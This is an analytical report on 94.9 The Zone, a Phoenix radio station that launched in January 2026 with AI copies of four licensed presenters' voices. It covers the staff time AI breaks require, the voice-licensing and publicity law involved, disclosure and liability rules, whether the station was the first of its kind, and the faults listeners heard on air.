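At just under an hour per four-hour shift, voicetracking the whole day takes about four and a half hours, plus preparation. At Salisbury's pace in Portland, it takes about seven hours. If software writes and generates the breaks, a person could listen to all 72 in half an hour. Correcting one break in ten, at two minutes each, would add about a quarter of an hour.

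| Method | Staff time for 18 hosted hours |
|---|---|
| Hosts voicetrack every break | About 4½ hours |
| A producer writes and generates every AI break, at the 2023 Portland pace | About 7 hours |
| Software writes and generates, and a person hears everything and corrects one break in ten | About 45 minutes |
| Software writes and generates, and nobody listens | None |

Most of the saving therefore depends on letting software write the scripts. Copying the voice saves nothing by itself, and in Portland it made the work slower. The saving is smaller than "no DJs" suggests, because voicetracking had already removed most of the labour. Cutting the work from four and a half hours to 45 minutes frees about 26 hours a week, roughly one part-time job, and the station still has to pay its supplier. These figures exclude the months spent building the voices and the programmer's work on the music.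 SonicTrek.ai can spread that work over many stations, but in January 2026 The Zone was its first, according to Ross.

Skipping the check would save only another 45 minutes a day. For an owner worried about an embarrassing mistake, checking is worth that time, at least for breaks that are ready in advance. Review is harder to justify for the storm warnings Denver describes, because their value depends on speed and any review delays them.

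### Where mistakes get in

Some mistakes come from changes to the playlist. If an hour runs long, the playback system or a producer may drop a song, and in the next break the host then names a song that nobody heard. Voicetracked shows have always had this problem. A station can reduce it by attaching each break to its song, so that both move or disappear together, or by generating the talk only a few minutes ahead. AI makes it practical to generate talk that late, though this again leaves less time to check it.

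Other faults come from the writing. Much of the text about music available to a language model was written for readers, who can reread a long sentence, unlike listeners in a car. It can also pack a band's year of formation, home town and critical reception into one sentence, which people don't do when introducing a song to a friend. Ross thinks source material meant for print has troubled AI hosts in general, and he heard the same problem in some of The Zone's frontsells. By January 2026 he considered writing and editing the harder problem, because the voices had improved. Stricter instructions and a human editor with a feel for radio both help.

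When an AI host uses a real presenter's voice, its script can also mislead listeners about that person's past. Denver suggests that his AI hosts could recall famous concerts. It is a joke when Phoebe claims to have been at one, but if the voice belongs to someone who worked in radio at the time, listeners may reasonably take the claim as that person's memory. A language model can easily invent such a memory. Whether presenters can forbid these lines depends on their contracts.

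The synthetic speech is weakest where the script gives the least guidance. A script doesn't mark where to breathe, so the model has to infer pauses from punctuation and from its training data, much of which may be people reading aloud. A long sentence with no commas can come out without a breath, and a telephone number can break in the wrong place, as happened to AI Ashley in 2023. Short sentences prevent many of these faults. In 2024 Microsoft reported that VALL-E's successor had matched human speakers in tests, but those tests used short, separate sentences, so they don't show that a voice can stay convincing through several hours of presenting.

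Local knowledge is harder to supply because little of it appears as news. TopicPulse can find a festival that people in Phoenix are discussing, but it is less likely to provide the pronunciations the speech software needs. Tempe is stressed on the second syllable, for example, and people in Prescott, north of the city, rhyme its name with "biscuit". A producer can fix each name once by spelling it phonetically, but someone who knows the area has to notice the mistake first.

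## The voice licences and the law on copied voices

The Zone uses the voices of four presenters, Dennis Constantine, Nicole Sandler, Kevin Malvey and Sean Marten, according to Phoenix New Times' *This iconic Phoenix alternative station returns after decades away*. Their contracts seem to be with SonicTrek.ai, since Joel Denver said in Radio Ink that they had "licensed their voices to us", and Zelus gets the voices as part of the format.

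### What is public about the four agreements

None of the four appears to have said publicly how much they are paid for the licence, how long it lasts, or whether they can reject a script or pull out. It is also unclear how many stations may use each voice, and what happens to it if the presenter dies or another company buys SonicTrek.ai.

When SonicTrek.ai launched in October 2025, Denver wrote on Facebook that real presenters had "created a voice library for us to use", according to RBR's *Denver, Agovino Partner For AI-Driven Radio Offering*. This suggests that the presenters made new recordings for at least the first formats, rather than licensing old tapes. Radio Ink's *Phoenix's AI Radio Station Welcomes Human Manager* describes The Zone's voices as those of "outside talent", so the presenters are probably not on Zelus's staff.

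Constantine designed the format, and Denver told BRANDwidth on Demand that Constantine is also the company's director of programming. He can presumably influence what his copy talks about, whatever the terms of his licence, while Sandler, Malvey and Marten may depend entirely on their licences for that influence. Because SonicTrek.ai is a syndicator, the same four voices could also be used in other cities.

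### The terms of a voice licence

There seems to be no published standard for AI hosts on music stations. The closest equivalent is in advertising, where SAG-AFTRA, the union for US actors and many broadcasters, has negotiated detailed terms for what it calls digital replicas. SAG-AFTRA's *2025 Commercials Contracts* (2025) explains the main terms, which also apply to audio advertisements. SAG-AFTRA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) covers an agreement with Narrativ, a platform where performers license copies of their voices for audio advertisements. Nothing public indicates that SonicTrek.ai has signed either agreement.

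| Term | The question for a radio presenter | The union's terms for advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | May the copy endorse products as well as introduce songs? | The performer consents to a reasonably specific description of the use |
| Number of stations | Does one fee cover Phoenix or every city? | Each new advertisement counts as a new engagement |
| Length | When does the licence end? | For new advertisements, the original one's maximum period of use or six months, whichever is longer |
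| Approval of words | Can the presenter refuse a script? | On Narrativ, the performer sees the draft and can decline |
| Payment | Does more use bring more money? | One and a half session fees, plus the usual fees for use |
| Withdrawal | What happens to the copy afterwards? | Narrativ must delete the copy and the recordings when a performer leaves |

Script approval is hard to apply to radio. A performer can easily read a 30-second advertisement before approving it, but the example station in the previous section had 72 breaks a day, some about the weather. A presenter could instead approve a description of the character, rule out subjects such as politics or invented memories, and ask for a log of everything the copy has said. For its one-day trial, Couleur 3 had people read every script before broadcast, its head told the Reuters Institute.

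The closest published price list for the use of a copied voice is the *AI and Dynamic Audio Commercial Waiver* (2026) from the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers. It covers advertisements that change with the listener's location, the weather or the time of day, similar to what The Zone's hosts are supposed to do between songs. Until March 2027, the producer pays a session fee of $600.60 for each advertisement made with the copy, another half session fee for customised parts, and $1,670.15 for a year's use. The performer earns $2,571.05 for one customised advertisement used for a year.

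If a station paid one session fee per break, 72 breaks would cost $43,243 a day. No small station could pay that, so a licence for an AI host needs some other basis, such as a monthly fee for each station or a share of revenue. The union's agreement with the voice-model company Ethovox is a precedent for sharing revenue. It splits a percentage of the model's gross revenue among performers according to how many hours each recorded (SAG-AFTRA, 2024).

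ReelWorld charges stations as little as $100 a month for each *AIVO* AI imaging voice, with unlimited use subject to a fair-use clause. It doesn't say how much it paid the people who made the original recordings. ReelWorld promises never to remove a voice that a client has licensed. A station would want that guarantee, but it is hard to reconcile with a performer's right to withdraw.

A licence should also cover a sale of the company and the presenter's death. Under the advertising contract that SAG-AFTRA (2025) published, a company that takes over a commercial cannot use the performer's replica until it has met the contract's replica rules itself. After a performer dies, Ethovox needs written consent from the estate before it can use the recordings. Some presenters would want their copies to stay in use after they die. According to Super Hi-Fi's *That radio DJ you hear might already be a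 robot*, the radio host Andy Chanley learned that he had lymphoma while recording his voice for a copy, and hoped the copy might some day help send his children to college. A licence that ended at death would have defeated that purpose. Without any clause on death, though, a family might have to go to court to stop the broadcasts.

### Rights over a voice

Copyright protects recordings but not voices, and the federal Copyright Act lets anyone make a new recording that only imitates an old one. The main protection for a voice is the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's identity. The best-known case is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Bette Midler had turned down a car advertisement, so the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court, applying California law, held that deliberately imitating a well-known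 singer's distinctive voice to sell a product could be unlawful. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

Arizona's only right-of-publicity statute is a narrow one covering soldiers' names and pictures. For everyone else, the right comes from court decisions. In *In re Estate of Reynolds* (2014), the Arizona Court of Appeals recognised the right and held that it can pass to a person's heirs. The usual legal definition covers names, likenesses and "other indicia of identity". A recognisable voice should count, but no leading Arizona case seems to have tested this with a synthetic voice.

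The launch coverage does not give the presenters' home states, but Sandler has long broadcast from South Florida, and Marten worked in Portland, Oregon. Florida's statute, section 540.08, has traditionally required consent for the commercial use of a name, photograph or other likeness, but has not mentioned voice. Oregon has relied on privacy claims developed by judges. The statutes in California and New York list voice, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 also covers simulated voices.

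Since all four presenters consented, these rights would matter mainly if somebody went beyond the licence. If the copy of Malvey's voice were used in furniture adverts in a city his contract did not cover, he might be able to sue for misuse of his identity as well as for breach of contract. The strength of the identity claim would depend partly on which state's law applied.

Some newer laws regulate the contracts themselves. California, Illinois and New York require a reasonably specific description of the intended uses when a replica will do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Importance of Digital Replica Consents Under the SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract* (2026). In California, section 927 of the Labor Code makes a vague replica clause unenforceable only if the performer also had no lawyer or union negotiating for them, so a vague clause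 can still bind a presenter who had a lawyer. Arizona does not appear to have an equivalent. Even in the other three states, such a law might not cover The Zone's licences, because SonicTrek.ai could argue that it bought the use of a voice, not a presenter's services, and that Sandler would never have worked the Phoenix shift in person.

A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would replace some of this patchwork with a national right in one's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that online platforms would have to take down replicas that the person had not licensed. On 30 September, Marsha Blackburn, one of the sponsors, tried to advance the bill on the Senate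 floor, but her fellow Republican Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill could affect stations like The Zone even though their voices are licensed. The version introduced in April 2025 would have limited an adult's licence to ten years and required a signed document describing the uses. If a final law kept the ten-year limit, presenters could renegotiate each time a licence expired.

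### Whether a station has to tell listeners

No FCC rule appears to require a music station to announce that its host is synthetic. The closest is section 73.1208, an older rule on recorded programmes, which requires an announcement when time is of special significance to the recorded material or when a station deliberately creates the impression that the material is live. An AI host who claimed to see rain through the studio window might come close to breaking it. But voicetracked hosts have sounded live for decades without announcing that their shifts were recorded, so an ordinary AI break is unlikely to cause legal trouble.

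In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI voices count as artificial voices under the law on robocalls, and that July it proposed requiring on-air disclosure of AI content in political advertisements. Neither the ruling nor the proposal covered music hosts.

State rules also leave a gap in disclosure requirements for AI radio hosts. A 2024 Arizona law requires labels on some deceptive synthetic media about candidates shortly before an election. New York's law on synthetic performers, in force since June 2026, covers advertisements but exempts audio ones. Arizona's consumer fraud law bans deception in selling or advertising goods and services, but a listener to free radio buys nothing from the host. Australia's new code would have required an announcement. The Zone has made one voluntarily. On the second day, Ross heard the copy of Constantine tell listeners that they were hearing his "avatar".

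### Who answers for what an AI host says

Under US broadcasting law, the company that holds a station's licence is responsible for everything it airs and cannot transfer that responsibility to a supplier. If an AI host swears during the day or gives the wrong rules for a contest, the FCC will pursue the licence holder. Zelus may be able to recover the cost of a fine from SonicTrek.ai under their contract.

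The FCC's hoax rule, section 73.1217, covers a false report of a crime or catastrophe only if the station knows the report is false and it foreseeably causes substantial public harm. If software wrongly announced a flood and nobody at the station had checked, the broadcast probably would not break the rule, even if it sent people onto the wrong road.

Defamation law is stricter. In most states a private person who sues over a false and damaging statement has to show that the defendant was at least careless, and airing scripts that nobody has read could be good evidence of carelessness. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a claim by the radio host Mark Walters over a false answer from ChatGPT, partly because the user had seen warnings about errors and had not believed the answer. Radio listeners get no such warning before each break, and the familiar voice of a real presenter may make them more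 likely to believe what they hear.

The presenter probably faces less legal risk, because they neither wrote nor spoke the words. A right to approve scripts could change that, since someone who approves a defamatory script has helped to publish it. Presenters who want control over their copied voices should also ask the company to cover their legal costs.

Advertisements carry a separate risk. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission and seven states, including Arizona, accused Google and iHeartMedia of airing nearly 29,000 endorsements of a phone by radio presenters, many of whom had never used it. The companies agreed to pay about $9.4 million. An AI host cannot try a product, so a first-person endorsement in Marten's voice would be legally safe only if Marten himself had tried the product and agreed with the words.

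### Whether consent is enough

The argument for licensing is that people own their voices and may sell the use of them like any other skill, which gives a presenter between jobs an income that would not otherwise exist. Without licensing, a voice may be copied with no permission or payment. Jack Post, a radio presenter in Melbourne, discovered a copy of his voice on a sports-betting account and then in a furniture company's instructional video. Nobody had asked him or paid him. The furniture company apologised and said it had simply subscribed to a website that supplied AI voices, according to RadioToday's *Double trouble*. ElevenLabs contrasted licensed voices with unauthorised copies to promote its marketplace of licensed celebrity voices, as Radio World's *ElevenLabs Launches AI Voice Licensing Marketplace* describes.

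That is a good answer to Post's complaint, but it leaves out the presenters who might have worked the shift. One licensed voice can fill every hour in any number of cities. QZVX summed up the likely result as "Just fire everybody, set up the automation, and lock the door." According to the Phoenix New Times and RadioInsight, Zelus, Futuri and SonicTrek.ai deny that the aim is to replace DJs, but a voice licence alone does not prevent a station from doing so.

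Voicetracking raised the same objection, and those hosts consented too. But each voicetracked shift still takes some of a host's time, which limits how many stations one host can serve. A voice model removes that limit. It also weakens the position of presenters who would rather refuse, because a supplier needs only a few voices and can move on to the next candidate. Unionised staff can at least bargain together. SAG-AFTRA's *AI, ICE and Media Consolidation* (2026) describes members at the public broadcaster NPR seeking firm limits on uses of AI that could threaten their work. Outside presenters who license their voices individually have no such leverage, and the people they might displace have no part in the negotiation.

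A high price for copied voices could protect those people better than consent does. Under the union's advertising terms, a generated performance costs one and a half session fees, more than hiring the performer for an ordinary session, so a producer would use the copy only for speed or flexibility. A station that gets unlimited use of a voice for $100 a month has a financial reason to use the copy instead of hiring someone, however willingly the original speaker agreed. Neither company has disclosed the fees for The Zone's licences, so it is unclear which of these arrangements they resemble.

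## The January 2026 launch and the claim to be first

The copied voices went on the air at 9:49 a.m. on Thursday 15 January 2026, presumably to match the frequency. 94.9 The Zone opened with U2's "Where the Streets Have No Name", followed by R.E.M., the Lumineers, Teddy Swims and Barenaked Ladies, according to Venta. Until that morning, 94.9 had rebroadcast The Wow Factor, an oldies station with no DJs, which continued at 95.1.

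### The owner and its signals

Zelus was new to radio, but its chief executive, Michael Cutchall, had held senior jobs at radio companies since 1992. From 2015 to 2020 he ran Riviera Broadcasting, which later became Desert Valley Media Group. Venta (2024) reports in *More On Zelus Media Acquisition Of Desert Valley Media Group* that Zelus agreed in August 2024 to buy Desert Valley's Phoenix stations for $3.25 million, with $2 million due at closing and the rest on a promissory note. Cutchall and the chief operating officer, Brian Dubiski, were each to own 45% of the buyer, and the head of sales, Art Morales, 10%. Radio Online's *Zelus Esports Closes on Buy of Four FMs in Phoenix* names the buyer as Zelus Esports, a Texas-based company with no other broadcasting interests.

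Three people own the whole company, so they can try something odd without persuading outside shareholders. A poster in the RadioDiscussions forum thread *The Zone Returns To Phoenix* remarked that everyone expected iHeartMedia to replace local hosts with AI, but a small local owner in Phoenix did it first.

The purchase included four full-power FM stations and two translators, and The Zone uses one of each. It is the HD2 subchannel of KZON, a 100,000-watt station at 103.9 whose main channel repeated Zelus's pop station, Hot 97.5. Listeners without an HD Radio receiver need either the online stream or K235CB, the translator at 94.9. K235CB transmits at 250 watts or less, but its signal reaches Tempe, the home of Arizona State University, and parts of downtown and Scottsdale.

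Posters on the forum disagree about how much of Phoenix that leaves out. In *K235CB 94.9*, one posted coverage maps and wondered why Zelus had bothered "with so little of the Metro covered". Another, in northeast Mesa, said that 94.9 and 95.1 both came in perfectly, even indoors. Both could be right, because the maps show the area where a station is protected from interference, and radios can often pick it up well beyond that area. The Mesa listener also found that 95.1 began to fade around Gilbert, further south. In places like that, Zelus lost some of The Wow Factor's audience by making room for the new station, although elsewhere it gave up only a duplicate signal.

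The parent station has since become more important to Zelus. RadioInsight's *Hot On The Move In Phoenix* (2026) reports that the company was about to complete a $1.5 million sale of 97.5 and was directing Hot's listeners to 103.9. That price is nearly half what Zelus agreed to pay for the whole group two years earlier. The sale does not include 103.9, so The Zone keeps the signal it depends on.

### Why Zelus revived an old name

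The first Zone was also called KZON, but it broadcast at 101.5 FM, with a signal that covered far more of the city. It started in 1992 and moved several times between Triple A, alternative rock and modern adult contemporary, a softer mix of current pop and rock. Its hosts included Mary McCann, known as "The Bone Mama", and Leah Miller, who had a show for local bands, according to the Phoenix New Times. In late 2005 the owner switched the station to talk, and 101.5 is now a hit-music station.

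The Zone has changed over the years, so people who miss it may be remembering quite different stations. *RADIO DAZE*, a 1990s column in Phoenix New Times, describes one of the changes. The station had been playing classic rock, a deep library of modern rock and some blues, under the slogan "ten in a row that you don't know". Within a couple of months it moved to a tight list of familiar songs and repeated them much more often. It also cancelled eight specialist shows, so human hosts were losing airtime there long before anyone could copy their voices. Bill Mitchell, who presented one called Blues Hangover, heard the news four days before his third anniversary on the air and did not get a last programme.

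The name still appeals to some listeners. When the Phoenix New Times collected Reddit users' memories of local radio, The Zone came up alongside The Edge and KUKQ, two better-known alternative stations that are also gone. But one RadioDiscussions poster said The Zone was a mess for much of its existence and couldn't see why anyone would want it back.

A familiar name is cheap promotion for an owner with a weak signal. Anyone who was 20 during the old station's run would have been between 40 and 54 when the new one started, which is within the 25-to-54 age group that radio advertisers commonly try to reach. Zelus already had the matching call letters, because 103.9 was KZON when the company bought it, and it reused the old logo.

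Mike O'Donnell, who worked in sales and management at the original station and became station manager about three months after the launch, has explained the commercial reasoning fairly plainly. In an April 2026 interview for HMA Public Relations' *#MediaMonday*, he says that he is telling the station's story to its old advertisers and that many former listeners are now decision makers around the city. He also says that those listeners asked for the station's return, but gives no figures. He told Radio Ink that the revival was "not a nostalgia play". That is hard to reconcile with the name, the logo and the old client list, although the playlist includes plenty of new music. Cutchall said that an old brand has value only if the owner changes the business model behind it. In RAMP's *Mike OD Back in The Zone*, he says he wants O'Donnell to make the station "meaningful and profitable".

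### The four presenters

Dennis Constantine, who designed the format, is the best known of the four in the trade. The AI copy of his voice seems to host mornings, since a forum listener heard it come on after the overnight hours. According to Ross, Nicole Sandler's copy hosts middays and Kevin Malvey's hosts the afternoon drive. The launch coverage gives no slot for Sean Marten, who comes from the Portland station KINK, though evenings are the obvious gap in the schedule.

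Venta calls all four Triple A veterans, and Ross saw dozens of comments from people in the industry who were delighted to have Constantine and Sandler back on the radio. Their connection to Phoenix is weaker. Mike Agovino of SonicTrek.ai spoke of "familiar localized voices", and O'Donnell said the station had returned with "some of the original jocks". In the published accounts, only Malvey fits either description, and "original jocks" is an overstatement even for him because he returned as a voice model. He worked at the first KZON in the mid-1990s, so an older listener might well recognise him. The other three would have been familiar mainly to people who had lived elsewhere or followed the format closely.

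### What the companies and the press called it

Radio Ink described an "all-AI on-air lineup". SonicTrek.ai called the station "AI-infused" rather than fully automated. According to the Phoenix New Times, Zelus promised "human music curation" in a press release and said the aim was to augment DJs.

These descriptions conflict less than they appear to, because each is about a different part of the station. Radio Ink was describing the voices between the songs. SonicTrek.ai was describing the choice of songs, which a person does seem to have controlled. Zelus's word, "augment," is the hardest to defend. 94.9 had no DJs before the launch, and the presenters' copies speak without them, so it is unclear whose work the software augments. If Zelus meant that the technology lets presenters appear on a station that could never have hired them, "augment" is a generous description.

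SonicTrek.ai also seems to have chosen its wording for the market. It has to win over station managers, many of them former hosts, so it has good reason to emphasize the role of people. In October 2025, Radio Online's *Denver, Agovino Launch SonicTrek.ai With Futuri Partnership* described the company's first four formats as "fully automated", though that may have been the reporter's phrase and not the company's. By January, SonicTrek.ai was distancing itself from the idea of full automation.

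There was a smaller disagreement over the station's format. Radio Ink called it Alternative, although Joel Denver of SonicTrek.ai calls it Triple A in the same article. Venta, Ross and the other trade reports also call it Triple A, which fits the playlist. In one stretch on the second morning, Ross logged Creedence Clearwater Revival, Depeche Mode, Peter Tosh and Gigi Perez. An alternative station might play two of those. The confusion is understandable because the first Zone often switched between the two formats.

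### Was it the first?

Radio Ink's headline calls The Zone's lineup "US Radio's First". Its reason is that earlier "AI-assisted formats" mixed automation with live or voicetracked hosts, while The Zone relies entirely on licensed voice models. The article does not name those formats or explain how Radio Ink looked for others.

The claim has four parts: the station is American, it is on broadcast radio, AI covers the whole lineup, and the hosts are AI, meaning that software produces their speech. Most known precedents lack at least one of these features.

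| Service | In the US? | On a broadcast signal? | Only AI hosts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ashley on Live 95.5, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No, part of one midday shift |
| Couleur 3, 2023 | No, Switzerland | Yes | For one day |
| Absolut Radio AI, from 2023 | No, Germany | Online first, with approval for digital radio in 2024 | Yes |
| Phoebe.FM, October 2025 | Yes | No, online only | Yes, a single host |
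| The Zone, January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, four hosts |

The claim would be false without the word "US", because Absolut Radio AI had already been running for two and a half years. The American stations that put AI hosts on FM before 2026, such as WHLF in Virginia with its AI morning show, used them for only part of the day, which supports Radio Ink's reasoning. Front Range Country in Denver doesn't count because its voices were human.

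Phoebe is the closest precedent. It ran around the clock with no human host and started three months earlier. Whether it counts depends on the meanings of "radio" and "lineup". If "radio" includes internet streams, as it does for many listeners, Phoebe was an all-AI American station before The Zone. Radio Ink could still argue that "lineup" suggests several presenters with their own shifts, but having four AI hosts instead of one is a weak basis for claiming a first. The stronger defence is that The Zone had an FM frequency, which anybody in range could find on a car radio.

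The Zone was the first station to take any of SonicTrek.ai's formats, so no other client of the company can have preceded it. Although SonicTrek.ai refers to a fifth format, the four "continuous" formats in Radio Ink's *SonicTrek.ai Launches AI Syndication Platform With Futuri* (2025) were products for sale, not earlier stations. When Denver spoke to BRANDwidth on Demand, only Phoebe and Starship were streaming, and the other two existed as demos.

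A client of another supplier might have launched a station hosted entirely by AI earlier. Futuri had offered software that could host a station all day since February 2023, and neither Futuri nor the FCC publishes a list of stations with AI hosts. WHLF's AI host had been on the air for months before Ross wrote about her. A small station with an HD2 signal and no press officer could have used AI for all its hosting without the trade press noticing. Nothing suggests that one did, but a single earlier example would disprove the claim to be first, and nobody seems to have searched for one systematically.

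Few sources claim that the station was first. Venta's launch report, Radio Online, the Phoenix New Times and RAMP's *SonicTrek.ai, Zelus Return AAA To Phoenix* don't make the claim. The published statements from Cutchall, Denver and Agovino discuss evolution, local content and sales, and none of them uses the word "first". Even Radio Ink dropped the word when it reported O'Donnell's appointment, and referred only to an all-AI lineup.

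The companies' silence is weak evidence against the claim, since they had reasons not to make it. "First all-AI lineup" is an awkward slogan for a supplier that wants clients to think about its human programmers. SonicTrek.ai's founder, Jimmy Risk, had also claimed a world first for Phoebe before then. A co-host of BRANDwidth on Demand introduced SonicTrek.ai as the "world's first totally AI radio format company", but that was a compliment to a guest about his business and doesn't show which station came first.

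Zelus still benefited from the attention. A later poster in *The Zone Returns To Phoenix* pointed out that an ordinary jukebox or voicetracked station on an HD2 subchannel and a translator would have attracted far less interest, locally or nationally, and congratulated the company on a clever way to get noticed.

"All-AI" also needs qualifying. The trade reports describe the station as AI-infused 24 hours a day, but a listener in the forum thread, who said they had been at the launch of the original KZON, heard "a couple unhosted overnight hours" before Constantine's copy came on. This single anonymous post about one night could describe a fault or a deliberate schedule, with four hosts covering the day and evening and only music overnight, as at many stations. Neither would involve a human host, so Radio Ink's claim still holds, but it would be wrong to say that an AI host is on air at every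 hour. "All-AI" also applies only to the hosts. The published accounts do not specify whether the station's recorded slogans use human or AI voices, and advertisements may well use human ones.

The Zone is the earliest publicly known US FM station with a regular lineup made up entirely of AI hosts, so its claim to be first is probably true in that narrow sense. It was not the first AI radio station, and it was the first all-AI station in the US only if internet radio doesn't count.

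## What the station sounded like and what became of it during 2026

The most detailed published account of The Zone on the air is by Sean Ross, the columnist who had been reviewing AI hosts since 2023. He listened during the station's first few days and published his column on 23 January 2026. He enjoyed the music and thought the voices had improved, but found much of the talk about songs badly written. Anonymous listeners on the RadioDiscussions forum were harsher, and some heard the station announce the wrong song or go silent.

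### The "avatar" and the local announcements

On the second day, Ross heard the AI host say in a copy of Constantine's voice, "This is Dennis Constantine. Actually, what you're hearing is my avatar talking." The host then explained the arrangement and remarked that it was a little odd to hear his thoughts expressed differently. Ross thought the break sounded fluid.

Few earlier stations had disclosed their AI hosts as clearly as The Zone. The explanation aired in the AI host's own voice and used the word "avatar", which gives a fair idea of the arrangement to someone who has never heard of a voice model. But a single break reaches only people listening at that moment. Couleur 3 repeated its reminder every 20 minutes, and Live 95.5 included the name "AI Ashley" in every synthetic break. It is unclear how often The Zone repeats its explanation.

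The station's imaging is vaguer. Ross noted the slogan "powered by intelligence, guided by taste", which leaves out the word "artificial", so anyone who missed the avatar break could take it for an ordinary boast. In another slogan, the station claimed to understand Phoenix and Arizona. That is a strong claim, since Malvey is the only member of the lineup known to have worked at the original station.

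It is also unclear who wrote the avatar break. The company was introducing its best-known presenter on the second day, so a person probably wrote or at least edited those lines. If so, the break is good evidence about the voice model but provides little evidence about the scripts that software writes for an ordinary afternoon.

Ross also found the local announcements fluent. The copies of Constantine and Sandler read notices about upcoming events, including a multicultural festival on the weekend after the launch. These scripts are easy, with a name, a place and a date, and listeners don't expect them to sound spontaneous because human hosts usually read them from a sheet too. Still, SonicTrek.ai had promised this kind of local material, and it seems to have worked from the first week.

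### Frontsells that sounded like reviews

The frontsells sounded stilted to Ross, who compared them to AllMusic.com, an online guide with short written reviews of records. One introduced Sting's "Desert Rose" as "a meditation on longing and mirage". A critic might write that, but few people would say it to a friend. A Phoenix host could more easily mention that the Algerian singer Cheb Mami shares the vocals, or joke about the desert.

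Ross is probably right to blame source material meant for print, but the instructions to the software may have made the problem worse. If they asked for a sentence about a song's meaning and supplied no facts, the language model could write about little except mood and theme. This is a guess, because SonicTrek.ai has not published its instructions. A producer could easily test a remedy by supplying one checked fact for each song and telling the model not to interpret the lyrics.

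The AI hosts gave these descriptions for songs that most listeners had known for years. Before brand-new songs, the station instead played stagers, short recorded announcements that a song is new. Ross suggested that just moving the descriptions to the new songs would be an improvement.

The Zone's first week supports Ross's view that the writing is now harder to get right than the voice. The copied voices sounded natural in a festival announcement but stiff in a frontsell, and a poor voice model would probably have spoiled both. Ross complained only mildly about the delivery, saying that AI hosts could loosen up a little, as DJs new to rock radio have always had to.

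He also allowed for the station being only five days old, since a new station with live hosts would have had clumsy moments too. That is fair for technical slips, but new human hosts learn from hearing themselves and from colleagues who tease them about lines like the one before "Desert Rose". Software will keep producing such lines until somebody changes its instructions.

### The songs

Ross's log from 8:30 a.m. on 16 January lists 15 songs. The oldest is Creedence Clearwater Revival's "Proud Mary", from 1969, and three are from 2025, by Sombr, Portugal. The Man, and Of Monsters and Men. Ross found the station very enjoyable song by song. He recognised the habits of Constantine, whose stations often play pop crossovers but also draw on the format's roots in album rock.

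One of the forum listeners, who had been at the launch of the original KZON, agreed with Constantine about the music, calling it a solid playlist in *The Zone Returns To Phoenix* and saying they couldn't fault any of his choices. The listener said the 1990s station had been harder to get into because it played even its most frequent songs only once a day. On the new station, the listener heard "Birds of a Feather", Billie Eilish's 2024 hit, every six to eight hours, a rate of three or four plays a day.

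A more familiar playlist leaves the hosts with less to do. Another poster pointed out that most people would recognise the songs without help, and car radios and streaming apps now show the title and artist anyway. The station had dropped the old Triple A custom of naming every song in a set, for which the listener from the KZON launch was grateful. That leaves a Triple A host mostly with telling stories and giving opinions about music, and Ross found the AI hosts weakest at this.

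### Faults that listeners reported

The other complaints come from anonymous posts in the same thread, written around the time of the launch. Nobody attached a recording, and neither company appears to have explained the faults, so the causes suggested here are inferences.

Two posters disagreed about the hosts' breathing. One said the imperfection was easy to hear because the voice took no breaths in its pauses. The other, who had listened to the translator the night before, heard breaths that were shorter and much louder than a normal presenter's. They may have heard different breaks. A voice model can leave breaths out or put them in the wrong places. The loud breaths may also have come from the station's audio processing. FM stations commonly boost quiet sounds so that listeners can hear them over road noise, and this boosts breaths too. A producer can turn down the breaths in a human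 recording before broadcast, but an automatic system may skip that step.

In a more embarrassing mistake, the AI host played a Moody Blues song and then told listeners they had just heard Smash Mouth, from 1996. (Smash Mouth's first album came out in 1997, so the year may also have been wrong.) Another poster heard one break that day in which the songs didn't match. Most likely, the playlist changed after the software had written the break, or the playback system picked up a file meant for another hour, so the voice and the script may both have worked as intended. Mistakes like this are especially damaging for an AI host because they remind the audience that nobody in the studio is listening to the music.

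The same poster heard several hours end with two minutes of silence between the last song and the next hour's programming. A new station has few advertisers, so an empty two-minute advertising slot would explain the whole gap. Breaks that ran shorter than planned could also have contributed. Stations usually prevent such gaps by scheduling an extra song at the end of each hour, which the system cuts off when the next hour starts.

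Silence like this could happen at any automated station, even one with no hosts, so it isn't evidence of the AI hosts' quality. But it suggests that nobody was monitoring the output closely. A person in the studio would have noticed the first gap within seconds and prevented the next one.

There were also complaints about how much the hosts talked. One poster called it excessive for a music station and didn't want every detail about the song that had just played. The listener from the KZON launch replied that stories about songs are a hallmark of Triple A and that The Zone aired only one an hour. The first poster was glad to hear it and admitted they hadn't listened for a full hour.

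The launch listener objected instead that the hosts named the last song and then jumped abruptly to trivia about the next one. The software may assemble a break from separate items, such as the title just played and a fact about the coming song, without writing anything to connect them. A human host would usually find a link or leave one of the items out. This would be another writing fault, probably an easy one to fix.

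### Whether the station needed hosts

This listener wanted to like the technology but found the breaks too robotic and stiff. The listener heard the hours without a host on a plane early one morning and enjoyed them much more than the copy of Constantine that followed. Another poster thought Zelus might have overcomplicated the station by adding AI hosts it didn't need, and might eventually drop them.

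Ross raised the same issue more gently. He wrote that for well-produced jockless stations, the difficulty has always been adding DJs who make the station better. The Wow Factor had built a following at 94.9 with no hosts, so the AI hosts had to improve on uninterrupted music, which is harder than sounding roughly as good as a voicetracked shift. Ross gave The Zone credit for trying. The forum listener, who had heard both versions within a few hours, thought it had failed, though this is a single listener's opinion based on one morning.

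The listener proposed turning the host into a comic, openly robotic character, as a Las Vegas station had once done with a sassy computer voice. That would be awkward at The Zone because the format depends on the reputations of four real presenters, and a comic robot would make no use of them. Constantine might also reasonably object to such a character speaking in his voice.

### The welcome from colleagues and the doubts of others

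Constantine and Sandler received dozens of delighted comments from friends in the industry. These show affection for the two presenters but are poor evidence about the AI hosts. Ross describes the comments as responses to the announcement, so many of the writers may not have heard the AI hosts at all.

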